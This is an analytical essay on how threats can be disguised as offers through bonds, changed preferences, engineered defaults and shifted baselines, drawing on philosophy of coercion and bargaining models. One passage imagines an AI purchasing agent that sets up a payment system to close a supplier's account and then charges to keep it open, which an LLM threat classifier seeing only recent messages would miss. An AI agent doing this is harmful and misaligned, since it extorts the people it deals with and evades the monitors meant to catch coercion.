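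Partial visibility gives less obvious results. "Evolution of Preferences" shows that a signal which fully reveals an opponent's preferences can destabilise a strict Nash equilibrium (one where anyone who alone changed their action would do worse), even if the signal is very rare. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that a signal which reveals almost nothing doesn't have this effect, however often players receive it. An occasional reliable look at Alice's preferences could therefore matter more than constant vague impressions.

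Heifetz and colleagues also give an example in which biases survive even though players observe them with some error. The error has a maximum size, so a strong enough signal still proves that someone is biased. In *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, Alger and Weibull (2018) survey the wider literature and conclude that evolution favours material self-interest only under fairly narrow conditions. Preferences must be private, and the population must be so large and well mixed that people with a rare new preference almost never meet one another.

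*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* describes how mutants can invade a population that follows a wasteful strategy. The mutants copy the population's behaviour when they meet its members and act efficiently among themselves. By this reasoning, people who only pretend to be hostile, and drop the pretence with one another, could displace the truly hostile. But their strategy is more complicated to learn and carry out, which might protect the truly hostile.

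### Wanting to retaliate

Philosophers of nuclear deterrence considered a similar change of preferences as a solution to a problem about rationality. *Gauthier on Deterrence* (Vorobej 1986) describes a nuclear power that hopes to prevent an attack by announcing that it will retaliate. If retaliating would only make things worse for it, it has trouble sincerely intending to retaliate, as Gauthier's farmer does with his own intention. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka 1978) raises the moral version of this problem. A defender threatens someone who is about to commit an unjust attack, but carrying out the threat might be wrong, for instance because the attacker is insane.

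The philosopher David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains*, sees no paradox if retaliation would serve one of the retaliator's real ends, even an end arranged in advance. Alice's bond gives her such an end, because she gets her deposit back if she presses the button. Duncan MacIntosh looks for such an end in the retaliator's own preferences.

*Retaliation Rationalized* (1991) starts from Gauthier's treatment of cases in which an agent does best by intending an act and then not performing it. *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality* (1992) argues that such an agent should revise her preferences. Other people will treat her well only if she isn't trying to maximise the satisfaction of her current preferences, so those preferences give her a reason to acquire different ones. With the new preferences, she can retaliate if her threat fails to deter and still be doing what she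 most wants. Gauthier's later objection to carrying out failed threats doesn't apply to her, because her reason for retaliating doesn't depend on the threat having been a good idea.

This is an odd basis for a preference, because MacIntosh's agent wants a thing for what wanting it will do for her, while people usually want a thing for what it is like. Alice would want Bob's ruin because the desire is profitable, although nothing about his ruin has become more attractive. MacIntosh tries to answer several objections, including that this is bad faith, that it confuses instrumental with intrinsic value, and that people can't change their values at will. The last of these would carry less weight against a software agent that could edit its own goals. He also addresses the charge that his view recommends immorality. That charge is hard to avoid here, since an extortionist could use the same reasoning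 as a nation trying to prevent a war.

Parfit (2001) argues against Gauthier's earlier defence of keeping useful dispositions. He imagines someone whose habit of ignoring threats once saved his life but is now about to get him killed, and asks why that person should keep the habit. Alice wouldn't ask that question after changing her preferences, because she would judge by her new ones. Before the change, she can still ask whether a likely $1,000 is worth the risk of becoming someone who spends $500 to ruin Bob and gets nothing in return.

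### An Alice who was always hostile

Now suppose Alice's preferences never changed. She has valued Bob's losses at 6 cents for as long as she has known him, and she would have pressed the button this week if she hadn't thought of asking to be paid not to.

Bob is buying something when he pays her, if the baseline is what would otherwise have happened. Against a moral baseline he is giving in to a threat, because she ought to leave his money alone however much she would enjoy destroying it. One participant in the 2010 discussion took the second view of a similar case, in which a man who loves blowing up cars demands $10,000 to spare yours. The participant considered this blackmail even though the man would prefer to blow up the car.

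Bob's policy should depend on whether refusing would prevent anything. If he is known to refuse, a reluctant Alice has no reason to make herself hostile. But an Alice who was always hostile will press him regardless, so refusing her costs him $10,000 without deterring others like her.

Suppose Bob's money is renewed every year, and every year he meets a different person with a button. Some of these people were always hostile. The rest would become hostile if they expected him to pay $1,000, and would lose nothing by it. Bob loses $1,000 a year if he pays everyone, whereas if he refuses everyone he loses $10,000 each time he meets someone who was always hostile. Refusing is cheaper on average as long as fewer than 10% of the people he meets were always hostile. If the price were $4,750, refusing would be cheaper as long as fewer than 47.5% were.

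If one in twenty were always hostile, refusing everyone would cost him an average of $500 a year. Paying only the always-hostile would cost him $50, so he would gain a lot by being able to tell them apart. (Even then, his willingness to pay might attract more of them.)

Examining Alice's present preferences won't help Bob, since they are the same in both cases. The visibility that the economic models require lets others see what a player wants now, but not how she came to want it. Perfect transparency would help a newly hostile Alice, because Bob could confirm that her hostility is real.

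Bob might learn more from her record. If she has always wanted to press the button but has owned it for years without doing so, her restraint needs some explanation. She might have been waiting for someone to pay her not to press it, but someone who has always been hostile will probably also have paid small sums to hurt people when there was nothing to gain. Bob can't check her record if she is a stranger to him or a newly created agent with no past.

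A long record can mislead him too. Carol's lifelong hostility is genuine, but last week Alice gave her the button.

An evolved preference is even harder to classify. Suppose spite became common among Alice's ancestors because their neighbours gave way to spiteful people. Alice has been spiteful all her life and never chose to be, yet she has the preference because spite makes people like Bob give way.

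## Building the harm into the situation

With a bond or a grudge, Alice still has to act to harm Bob if he refuses. She could instead create a danger before she talks to him, then charge him for stopping it. This is an engineered default, because by the time she makes her proposal, Bob will come to harm if nobody does anything.

Suppose Alice spent $500 yesterday on a device that will wipe out Bob's $10,000 at midnight unless she enters a code. Today she asks him for $1,000 to enter it.

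| | Alice has | Bob has |
|---|---|---|
| The day before yesterday | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Tomorrow, if nobody does anything more | $9,500 | $0 |
| Tomorrow, if Bob pays and Alice enters the code | $10,500 | $9,000 |
| Tomorrow, if Bob refuses and Alice enters it anyway | $9,500 | $10,000 |

Alice raises Bob from zero to $9,000 if the baseline is today, but takes $1,000 from him if the baseline is the day before yesterday. She can truthfully tell him that only she can save his money and that he would have lost it if she hadn't called.

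The device avoids the button's credibility problem because Alice has spent her $500 before Bob hears anything, and she can't get it back. If he refuses, she doesn't have to do anything more for the harm to happen.

But Alice also loses nothing by entering the code, so at five to midnight she would do better to accept $50 than to get nothing, and Bob may refuse to pay more. The device determines what happens without a deal, but not the price of a deal. Under Nash's bargaining solution, Bob would pay $5,000. Alice would end up $4,500 ahead, slightly less than the $4,750 she gained by binding herself to press the button, because she has to pay for the device even if they reach a deal.

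Bob won't learn much by examining her. She may bear him no ill will, have posted no bond, and even regret what she did. If she lost the code, he would still lose his money. Her accounts would look much like those of an honest locksmith who spent $500 on tools yesterday and charges $1,000 to open a jammed safe.

It is also too late for Bob to deter Alice by refusing. That could have worked only if, when deciding whether to buy the device, she had expected him to refuse. Refusing now would cost him $9,000 and at most discourage the next person.

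### From the rescuer to the timer

People who charge to get others out of danger differ in how much they did to create it. A stranger who finds Bob drowning and asks $1,000 to pull him out had nothing to do with his falling in. Her price may be outrageous, but he would have drowned if she had stayed at home.

An insurer didn't create the danger either, but it sells relief before anyone knows whether the harm will happen, so it benefits from Bob's fears. It may send him vivid pictures of burnt houses, and he may overpay if he misjudges the odds. But the insurer's business doesn't make his house any more likely to burn down.

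A protection racket also charges people who are afraid of fire, but the racketeers are the ones who set the fires. Their customers would be better off if the racket had never existed, although some rackets also keep other criminals away, so part of the fee may buy real protection. The racketeers have to maintain the danger by burning down a shop now and then, or at least by showing that they could. They also have to act against each shopkeeper who refuses to pay, because his shop would be safe if they did nothing.

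Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can sell the key. The files are already encrypted when the demand arrives. If the attackers do nothing more, the files remain unreadable, so the key really is a remedy.

Now suppose an attacker has locked a time bomb around Bob's neck and wants money to unlock it. The attacker doesn't need to do anything more either, but the harm is still to come and can't be undone once it happens. Bob has little time to haggle or to find someone else who can remove the bomb. If the attacker walks away, he has killed Bob, whereas a stranger who walks away from a drowning man has only failed to save him. Alice's device works the same way, with money at stake instead of a life.

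Asking only what would happen if the proposer did nothing more gives odd results in these cases. The racketeers count as making a threat, because their inaction would be harmless, but the ransomware attackers and the bomber do not, even though they have already done more to their victims.

### Two employers on an island

Zimmerman asks how the target came to need relief, and whether a wage offer is coercive when the worker's only alternative is starvation. The political theorist C. B. Macpherson held that workers without capital have no choice but to sell their labour, and so are coerced. Nozick replied that such a worker chooses voluntarily as long as everyone else has acted within their rights.

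Zimmerman tries to answer without first settling who has which rights. He thinks coercion is wrong because it undermines freedom. This is a little awkward to explain, since a robber's victim does what he most wants to do once the gun is out. But he doesn't want to face the choice between his money and his life at all, and Zimmerman thinks this frustrated wish makes the victim unfree.

His central case, which comes from the philosopher Stephen Stich, involves two employers. A kidnaps a worker from the mainland, where there are much better jobs, and abandons him on the beach of an island where A owns a factory. The next day, A offers him one of the factory's bad jobs as an alternative to starving. B owns the only other factory on the island, and its jobs are just as bad. B had no part in the kidnapping, but he sees the worker's plight, gets to him before A and makes the same proposal.

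Zimmerman concedes that both employers make genuine offers, since a starving man would rather have the choice than not, and that both exploit the worker. But he thinks only A coerces the worker. A wrongs him first by making him vulnerable and again by taking advantage of his vulnerability, while B only takes advantage of it. If a storm had washed the worker ashore, he would be just as unfree, but nobody would have made him unfree.

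On this account, an offer is coercive if the target would strongly prefer some other starting position, that position is feasible, and the proposer actively prevents the target from being in it. The feasibility condition excludes starting positions that history, technology or the economy puts out of reach. It also raises the question of whether the proposer's losses count against feasibility, since a slave owner would lose a great deal by freeing his slaves, yet freeing them is plainly feasible. Zimmerman answers that they count when the proposer is merely failing to help the target, but not when he is actively preventing the target from being in the preferred position. So B, unlike A, could plead that he can't afford to ship the worker home.

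A proposer can keep someone from a better starting position without pushing them into danger. In another of Zimmerman's cases, the proposer knows that a man who can't swim is going boating, and takes the life jacket out of the boat. When the boat capsizes, the proposer offers an easy rescue in return for the man's life savings. Zimmerman counts this as coercive. He says the same of a seller who quietly buys up all the penicillin and then charges an infected patient an outrageous price. If all the other penicillin had been destroyed without the seller's involvement, charging the same price would be exploitation but not coercion.

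Alice meets these conditions. Bob would much prefer to have $10,000 and no device, and that was his situation until she changed it. If he extends his policy of refusing threats to cover coercive offers, he will refuse hers.

However, Alice could get round this policy by selling the code to Dave for $900 and letting him ask Bob for $1,000. Dave didn't build the device and only withholds help, so he seems to be in the same position as B, whose offers Bob accepts. Alice still makes a profit of $400.

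### The stolen car

Zimmerman reports the most awkward objection to this account in a footnote, crediting it to an editor of the journal that published the account. Q can't earn a living without a car. In one version, he scrimps and borrows to buy one, and many years later P steals it. P then offers to return it if Q performs a moderately disagreeable task. In the other, Q stole the car from P, who owns many. Years later, P finds it, takes it back and makes the same offer.

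In both versions, P removes Q from a position Q strongly prefers, so both offers should be coercive on Zimmerman's account. But in the second version, P was only recovering his own property. If that makes his offer acceptable, the account needs to refer to rights after all. Zimmerman replies that he isn't sure what to think about the second version, and that if his account best explains why coercion is wrong, we may have to give up a few intuitions.

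Zimmerman may not have to give this one up, because another of his examples suggests a way to keep it. Two prosecutors each charge a defendant with trafficking in heroin, then offer to accept a guilty plea to possession. One believes he can prove the trafficking charge and thinks of the plea bargain only after bringing it. The other believes his case is weak and brings the charge to frighten the defendant into a deal. Zimmerman thinks only the second prosecutor's offer is coercive, because only he brought the charge to make the defendant vulnerable.

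An owner who takes back his car because he wants it, and later thinks of a task for the thief, resembles the first prosecutor. His intention could excuse him without any appeal to his rights. But by the same test, an owner who took the car back only to get the task done would be coercing the thief, and people who think he may do as he likes with his own car won't accept that. Zimmerman says he is unsure whether the intention is always necessary.

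The account also relies on a distinction between preventing and not helping, which is hard to draw when the proposer controls something the target needs. Zimmerman describes workers and local supporters in Youngstown, Ohio, who tried to buy a steel plant that its owner had decided to close. A feasibility study supported the plan, but the group couldn't raise the capital. Zimmerman leaves open whether the people who controlled the capital were preventing an alternative or only declining to help. Later wage offers to those workers might be coercive in the first case, but were at most exploitative in the second.

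### A seller who profits from not selling

Economists use a participation constraint to describe what the target will accept, which is the condition that a deal must leave the target at least as well off as refusing would. They usually take the payoff from refusing as given, but in an engineered default, the proposer chooses it.

Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, study a seller with a single object that some buyers would hate to see in the hands of others. The seller announces rules for a sale, and each buyer decides whether to take part. The seller can't charge a buyer who stays out. But staying out doesn't protect the buyer, because someone else may get the object. The seller can therefore make refusal as unpleasant as possible by promising to give the object to whichever rival the refuser fears most. The participation constraint for each buyer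 is then:

Payoff from taking part ≥ −(the buyer's loss if the most feared rival gets the object)

Suppose two hostile neighbours each value a missile at $4 million, and each would lose $10 million if the other had it. The seller announces that if one stays out, the other can have the missile. If both take part, he will keep it and charge each just under $10 million. Each does better by taking part, whatever the other does, so the seller collects nearly $20 million and still has the missile.

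Jehiel and colleagues prove that this is the most any seller could get when every possible sale would do more harm to the other buyers than the object is worth to its new owner. The seller keeps the object, and each buyer pays an amount equal to "his worst fear". When some sale would do less harm than the object is worth to its new owner, the seller makes a sale, and the buyers who don't get the object may still have to pay.

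Both neighbours would be better off if they agreed to stay out, since neither would pay and the seller would keep the missile. But once one stays out, the other can buy the missile for slightly less than it is worth to him, so the agreement is hard to keep unless they can pay each other to honour it.

Uncertainty weakens the seller's position, but the seller can still charge fees. In an example with two buyers, the object's value to each buyer and the harm each would do by owning it are private and range from 0 to 1. Buyers who have no chance of getting the object still pay 3/8. The seller expects to collect about 1.11 in total, more than the object could be worth to anyone.

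Jehiel and colleagues had in mind Ukraine, which inherited part of the Soviet nuclear arsenal, including 176 intercontinental missiles. It agreed to give the weapons up, and in 1994 it received $350 million in American economic aid and another $350 million towards dismantling them. Ukraine hadn't built the arsenal to charge for removing it, and keeping it would have been very expensive, so the payments don't show that Ukraine was extorting anyone. But in the model, a seller who had built the missiles for that purpose would collect the same payments.

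The seller also has to keep his word. After collecting $20 million from the neighbours, he still has a missile that either of them would buy for $4 million. If they expect him to sell it anyway, they won't pay him as much to keep it. Ukraine could destroy the weapons to reassure the countries that paid it.

### Paying to make refusal worse

The seller in that model needs only an object that people fear. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, study employers who spend money to make refusal worse, as Alice did with the device. An employer meets a worker, buys some amount of "guns" and offers her a contract. "Guns" stands for anything that makes it costly to turn him down, such as guards, confiscated identity papers or a court system that favours employers. If she refuses, she gets her outside option minus the harm the guns do her as she escapes. The participation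 constraint is:

Expected pay − expected punishment − cost of effort ≥ *ū* − *g*

Here *ū* is the value of her outside option and *g* is the amount of guns. If her outside option is worth 10 and the employer uses guns to reduce it by 4, she will accept a contract worth 6. The employer never offers more than he must, so each extra unit of guns lowers her welfare by one unit.

Coerced workers also work harder in this model. The employer pays a wage only when the work succeeds, and guns let him reduce that wage. More effort makes the work succeed more often, so the employer saves on wages more often. Employers who want more effort therefore buy more guns. Acemoglu and Wolitzky use this to explain why some economic historians found high productivity among slaves in the American South. That productivity doesn't show that the slaves benefited from the arrangement.

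Coercion always lowers the combined welfare of employer and worker. Guns are a costly way of transferring welfare from one to the other, and they can also make the worker exert more effort than is efficient. Alice's device is wasteful in the same way, since she and Bob had $20,000 between them before she bought it and can have at most $19,500 afterwards.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that employers buy fewer guns to coerce workers with better alternatives, even though such workers are harder to keep. These workers are expensive to motivate, so the employer settles for less effort and has less use for guns. A worker who foresees this has an extra reason to learn skills that would help her elsewhere, and a reason not to become too useful where she is. Bob could take a similar precaution by keeping some of his money where Alice's devices couldn't reach it.

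In the basic model, the employer buys guns after meeting a worker. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also consider employers who must buy guns before they know whether they will meet a worker. Coercion then tends to be more attractive where workers are plentiful, because the guns are less likely to go unused. Similarly, Alice has more reason to build a device in advance if it would work on many people like Bob.

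### Dangers that nobody planned

An employer can benefit from other employers' guns even if he has none. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a worker who escapes may run into another armed employer. Suppose that life outside the coercive sector is worth 10 to her, that each armed employer can use his guns to leave her 2 below her outside option, and that half of all escapes end with another such employer. Her outside option is then worth only 8. An unarmed employer could hire her on terms worth 8 instead of 10, although he had done nothing to her. He is in much the same position as B on the island.

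The danger can also arise without anyone intending it. Imagine a city where photographers choose where to work for reasons such as the light or the rent. Each needs $30,000 a year to stay in business and earns $25,000 from ordinary pictures. Those who happen to work near certain hotels sometimes catch adulterous couples in the background, and earn another $10,000 from couples who pay to keep the pictures private. After a few years, all the other photographers have gone out of business. Couples who visit the hotels now run a serious risk of being photographed by someone who will want money.

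These photographers are near the hotels because couples pay to have pictures suppressed, even though none of them chose his spot in order to catch couples. Each can honestly say that he was photographing something else and that he loses a sale by suppressing the picture. Inherited spite can persist in the same way, because other people give way to it.

Removing one photographer wouldn't help the couples much, since another would probably photograph them. Zimmerman discusses the same difficulty in a perfectly competitive labour market. If one employer withdrew his offer, the worker would face an identical one from another, so by that comparison no single employer makes him worse off. Zimmerman thinks we can find out whether such offers are coercive only by imagining the whole type of offer removed and seeing whether something better is feasible. If nobody sold silence to couples, the photographers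 near the hotels would earn $25,000 like the rest and would also have to close.

A general policy of refusing to pay would therefore protect the couples, even though no photographer would have to change his mind. But a single couple who refused would have almost no effect on where photographers work, and might see their picture in the newspaper.

### Consequences that a mechanism imposes

Researchers who study bargaining between AI agents have to decide which messages count as threats. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026), two agents based on a large language model bargained over road space, one for autonomous vehicles and the other for human drivers. The agents had five rounds to make compatible claims. If they failed, a fallback rule divided the road in proportion to the two groups' traffic densities. They reached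 agreement in 69.4% of 1,080 trials.

A language model then gave each message one of six labels. Its instructions were to choose "threat" if an agent signalled that it would make its opponent's situation worse unless the opponent gave way. A message did not count as a threat merely because it mentioned the fallback or described a "mechanism-imposed consequence", unless it explicitly used the fallback as leverage.

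These instructions make sense for the experiment, because the fallback depended only on traffic densities, which neither agent could change. They would work less well where an agent could write the fallback rule. Suppose a purchasing agent configures a payment system on Monday to close a supplier's account at midnight on Tuesday. On Tuesday the agent tells the supplier that the account is due to close and that keeping it open costs $1,000. The message politely describes what the payment system will do.

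The exception for leverage might catch this message, but only if the classifier classified it as pressure. Zhou and colleagues gave the classifier only the current message and the opponent's previous one, with nothing from before the negotiation. Even a human reader would need Monday's configuration log, in addition to those two messages, to tell whether the agent had set the rule or was only reporting it.

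## Why no observable baseline appears immune

If Bob could see everything Alice had ever done, and why, he would have little trouble telling her threats from her offers. Usually he sees only the situation when she makes her proposal, and perhaps some of what came before, so he needs a baseline he can work out from that. Philosophers have suggested several, but Alice can get round each of them with a bond, a change of preferences, a device or repetition.

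### The moment before the proposal

Bob might use as his baseline what he could expect a minute before Alice spoke. In 1975 the philosopher Hillel Steiner proposed comparing both of the target's choices with what would have happened if nobody had proposed anything. Stevens (1988), in *Coercive Offers*, thinks this comparison is too crude. Someone who offers a handful of beans for a cow is making an offer, even if the owner would rather keep the cow. Steiner's criteria don't count it as an offer, because they require accepting to be better than refusing.

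Stevens compares how each of the target's possible actions would turn out with and without the proposal. A threat makes one action worse, while an offer makes one better. Both leave the other action as it was.

He then describes two robberies. In one, a highwayman points a gun at a traveller and says "Your money or your life". Without the proposal she would have kept both, so he has threatened her. In the other, he first announces that he is going to kill her. Some time later, with the gun still at her head, he says the same words. By then she expects to die whatever she does. Keeping her money is no worse than it was before the proposal, and handing it over is now much better, so by Stevens's criteria the highwayman has made her an offer.

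Stevens accepts this result. He imagines the highwayman pleading that he gave his victim two options where she had one, and replies that this doesn't excuse him at all. He concludes that some offers are coercive, and that the difference between a threat and an offer doesn't matter morally in itself. That may be right about the highwayman, but Bob's policy still depends on whether a proposal counts as a threat or an offer.

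Alice can copy the highwayman without saying anything first. Any of her preparations will do if it is in place when she calls and Bob knows about it. She may not even need to prepare. Stevens, who works with the consequences that the target expects, describes a speaker who means to threaten someone with death but doesn't know that she already believes he will kill her. To her, the proposal is a very welcome offer. So a rumour that Alice is about to burn Bob's money might be enough, if Bob believes it.

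### The usual course of events

One afternoon's expectations are easy to change, so Bob might use what normally happens to him as the baseline. The bond Alice posted last week doesn't change this baseline, since nobody has ever burned his money. To shift it, she has to press the button every January for some years, as the slave owner did to make his beatings normal.

Bob could widen the pattern to include how people in general treat one another. Alice can hardly change that by herself, but Bob would have to decide which people to count, and pressing might be common among people who own buttons like hers.

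### What Alice would otherwise do

Bob could also study Alice and ask which action would be best for her if she couldn't make any demand. By this test, her demand is a threat when she has only the button, but an offer once she has posted the reworded bond.

He can improve on this by asking what Alice would like to do if nobody were going to fine or pay her. The bond then no longer helps her, but changing her preferences still does.

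### Frankfurt's subtraction baseline

Harry Frankfurt's essay "Coercion and Moral Responsibility" (1973) instead compares how the target would fare with and without the intervention the proposer says she will make. The proposal is a threat if the intervention would leave the target worse off, and an offer if it would leave the target better off.

This works well against Alice's button. Her intervention is pressing it, and if she doesn't, Bob keeps his $10,000. Neither the size of her bond nor how much she would enjoy ruining him matters.

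It works badly against the device. Alice's intervention is now entering the code, and if she doesn't enter it, Bob will have nothing by morning. Frankfurt's comparison, as Stevens sets it out, removes only the intervention named in the proposal. To remove more, such as her building the device, Bob would have to know what else she had done.

The test also has trouble with ordinary proposals to withhold something. A parent tells a child there will be no pocket money if the misbehaviour goes on. Handing over the money is the intervention, and without it the child gets nothing, so the proposal seems to count as an offer. A magistrate tells an offender he won't fine her if she pleads guilty. The fine is the intervention, and without it she pays nothing, so the proposal seems to count as a threat. Stevens thinks both results are backwards.

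Frankfurt saw the problem and added three conditions under which refusing to provide a benefit amounts to a threat: the target can't readily get the benefit elsewhere, needs it to avoid a serious loss of welfare, and faces an unfair or improper price. A lecture handout on the essay, *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026), explains that the proposer then has the target "in his power". In the handout's example, a man with magic seven-league boots is not in a robber's power because he can leave at once, so "your money or your life" is at most an ineffective threat to him.

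Alice's device meets all three conditions, at least for a reader who knows the story. Only she has the code, Bob would be ruined, and $1,000 is an unfair price for stopping something she started. But she could give the code to two friends, who each sell it for $1,000, so that Bob no longer depends on any one seller. Or she could set the device to burn only $2,000 and ask for $500, so that losing the money would not ruin him.

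Stevens thinks Frankfurt's second and third conditions are wrong in any case. A man who owes a woman a million dollars, and will pay only if she does him a favour, is threatening her even if she is too rich to need the money. And an employer who tells an embezzler that she will lose her job unless she stops stealing is threatening her, even though the demand is fair.

Fairness is also the condition Bob can't check by looking at the device. A locksmith could fairly charge $1,000 to disarm a device a stranger had built. To know whether Alice's price is fair, Bob needs to know who built the device, or have some view of what people owe one another.

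### Before they met

Finally, Bob could use as his baseline what he could expect before he and Alice had any dealings. Nothing she does after that can lower this baseline, but she can still prepare before they meet.

One of Nozick's examples shows how little the target might notice. A stranger offers a drug addict drugs if the addict will beat someone up. The police arrested the addict's usual supplier that morning, and both men know the stranger had nothing to do with it. Stevens classifies this as an offer, because the stranger would otherwise have given him no drugs. If the stranger had secretly tipped off the police the night before, every entry in Stevens's comparison would be the same.

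| Bob's baseline | How he works it out | What gets Alice past it | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| The moment before the proposal | What he could expect a minute before she spoke | A bond, new preferences or a device already in place | A bare demand |
| The usual course of events | What has normally happened to him | Pressing the button every January for years | A bond, grudge or device that he meets for the first time |
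| Her present incentives | What would pay her best if she could make no demand | The bond | New preferences |
| Her present preferences | What she would like to do if nobody would fine or pay her | New preferences | The bond |
| Subtraction | What would happen if she didn't intervene | The device | The bond or new preferences |
| Before they met | What he could expect before they had any dealings | Anything she prepared beforehand | Anything she did afterwards |

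Bob could use all six baselines at once and refuse any proposal that counts as a threat on at least one of them. Alice would then have to work much harder to manipulate him, but she could still do it. For ten years, she could install a hidden device that burned his money each January, then call him, posing as a stranger who knew how to stop the next burning. This would cost her $500 a year, or $5,000 in total. It would probably fool him, though she would need several payments to make it worthwhile.

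### The general argument

Alice's success doesn't depend on these particular baselines. The same reasoning seems to apply to any test that Bob can carry out on what he sees. It has four premises:

1. Bob classifies a proposal by what he can observe when it arrives.
2. Alice acts before then, and can alter what he will observe.
3. Bob concedes more readily to offers than to threats.
4. Altering what he observes costs Alice less than the extra concessions are worth.

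If all four hold, Alice gains by shifting the baseline.

Suppose Bob concedes to 10% of threats and 90% of offers, and Alice wants $1,000. A bare threat brings her $100 on average and an apparent offer brings her $900. Leaving aside the cost of carrying out the harm, any disguise that costs less than $800 is worthwhile:

Value of the disguise = (chance he accepts an offer − chance he gives in to a threat) × the demand

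If Alice makes a bare threat, she can back down at no cost, but with a bond she has to press the button whenever Bob refuses. He refuses one time in ten, so the harm costs her $50 on average, and the most she should pay for the disguise falls to $750. With the device, a single $500 purchase covers both the disguise and the harm. She makes $400 on average, compared with $100 from the bare threat.

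### Where the premises could fail

Better records would let Bob classify proposals by more than how things look when he receives them. If every escrow agent had to list bonds in a public register, he could see that Alice had acquired her reason to press the button the day before she called. He could learn what an AI agent was going to do from its source code, but he would also need the earlier versions to see whether someone had recently changed its preferences.

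Alice would respond by acting before the records began, or by using people they didn't cover. But if Bob had complete and reliable records of everyone involved, he could ask why the harmful option existed at all, and the argument would no longer apply to him.

Alice may be able to influence a baseline even when nature or a third party sets it. In the traffic experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the fallback rule depended on traffic densities that neither agent could change, but a company with a real fleet could change them by sending out more cars before the talks began.

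An example in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) raises the same doubt. The European Union and a candidate country negotiate the tariff that the country will charge on imports from the Union while it prepares to join. If they fail to agree, the country keeps its existing tariff and doesn't join. The country sets its own tariffs and could have raised this one the year before, so the existing tariff is not the fixed background fact it looks like.

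Even if a third party fixed the no-deal outcome, the country could still gain by misrepresenting its preferences. In Kıbrıs's example, both sides get a payoff of zero if talks fail, and the Union's payoff from a deal is 1 − *t*, where *t* is the tariff on a scale from 0 to 1. If the country dislikes risk and its payoff is the square root of *t*, Nash's solution gives a tariff of one third. If it can convince others that it is indifferent to risk, with a payoff of *t*, the tariff rises to one half.

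In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, Anderson gives a reason to expect that proposers will usually have had time to prepare. Most coercers have to take steps before they can coerce anyone. An armed robber has to acquire a weapon, carry it, make its existence known and be ready for the obvious countermeasures. Anderson complains that theories centred on the target instead treat the coercer "as a kind of accident or natural disaster".

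Although these steps use resources, shifting the baseline may require few extra ones, because Alice has to take many of the steps even if she doesn't mind looking like an extortionist. She needs some bond just to make Bob believe that she will press the button, and making that bond also disguise the threat may take little more than changing the wording.

Bob could make disguising threats useless to Alice by treating offers and threats the same way. Suppose he can't tell honest trades from disguised threats, so he must accept or refuse both, and refusing both would deter all the threats. Each honest trade like the purchase of the machine gains him $9,000, and each disguised threat that he attracts costs him $1,000. He should accept everything unless the threats outnumber the trades by more than nine to one. If the price in both cases were $4,750, he should start refusing once there were about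 1.1 threats for every trade. Alice can therefore count on him to keep accepting apparent offers, as long as she and others like her aren't too greedy.

If many people disguise threats as offers, they spoil the tactic for one another. Anderson describes how this happens with bluffs. People who make threats they can't carry out rely on the reputation of people who can, and if too many of them do it, threats in that place lose their force. Disguised threats could weaken offers in the same way, and honest sellers would lose customers.

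The last premise depends on the size of the demand and on the risk that Bob will discover what Alice did. If she demanded only $500, the disguise would be worth at most $400, so she wouldn't buy the device unless it worked on several people. If she demands $1,000, and Bob responds as he would to a threat whenever he sees through the device, it is worth buying only if the chance that he sees through it is below 37.5%. Imperfect detection can therefore be enough to deter her, but someone who could spread the device's $500 cost over a hundred targets would still make money even if nearly all of them saw through it.

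### Choosing a date

Bob could use an earlier baseline, such as how things stood a year ago. This would protect him from anyone who hadn't made preparations by then. But if Alice knows the rule, she can build the device 13 months in advance. At 5% interest, waiting a year for $1,000 costs her about $50. If Bob moves the baseline back to five years ago, some people like her will give up, but those willing to plan that far ahead can still profit.

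Bob could set his baseline at one past date and never update it. Nobody can now change how things stood on that day, so this baseline is safe from new manipulation, but it becomes less relevant every year. Suppose Bob had only $2,000 on that date and has $10,000 now. If Alice threatens to burn $7,000 of it, he will have at least $3,000 left, which is above his baseline, so he would have to call her threat an offer.

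An early baseline date also makes honest people look like extortionists, including the merchant in Frankfurt's objection to Nozick, who merely raises his prices. Stevens concedes that his own criteria have a similar flaw. Under them, any price rise by a monopolist is partly a threat, but he thinks Frankfurt is right to call it just a poorer offer.

An intermediate date won't settle every case either. In a variation on his story about the first edition of *On Liberty*, Anderson has already contracted to sell the book at an agreed price, but he notices how eager the buyer is and refuses to hand it over unless she pays more. If the baseline is the day before the contract, she has lost nothing and he is only driving a hard bargain, but if it is the day after, she is worse off than she could expect and he may be coercing her. Anderson thinks theorists could disagree about this case.

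Most people would probably want to use the later date for the bookseller and the earlier one for Alice, although her bond, like his contract, is a commitment made before the proposal. The cases differ because the bookseller's contract gave the buyer a claim on him, while Alice's bond gave Bob nothing, and Bob can't learn that from the dates.

### Following the proposer's alternatives or ignoring them

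If Bob's baseline follows what Alice would really do without a deal, it will change correctly when a merchant's costs rise or a neighbour sells her spare machine to someone else, but it will also change when Alice posts a bond. If he ignores her real alternatives, she can't move the baseline by changing them, but he will sometimes mistake an honest trade for a threat, or the reverse.

Bargaining theorists face a similar choice about the disagreement point, which is what each side would get without an agreement. Most of the rules Kıbrıs surveys for picking an agreement depend on this point. One exception is the utilitarian rule, which picks whichever agreement gives the largest total payoff and so can leave someone worse off than if she had walked away.

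Suppose Alice and Bob can choose between two plans, and will get 4 each if they don't agree.

| | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Plan B | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| No agreement | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The utilitarian rule selects plan A, which Alice would refuse. Kıbrıs notes that one can fix this by considering only agreements that leave everyone at least as well off as disagreement. That rules out plan A and leaves plan B. But this fix gives Bob a reason to damage Alice's position. If he can reduce her disagreement payoff from 4 to 1, plan A becomes acceptable to her, and he gets 10 instead of 5.

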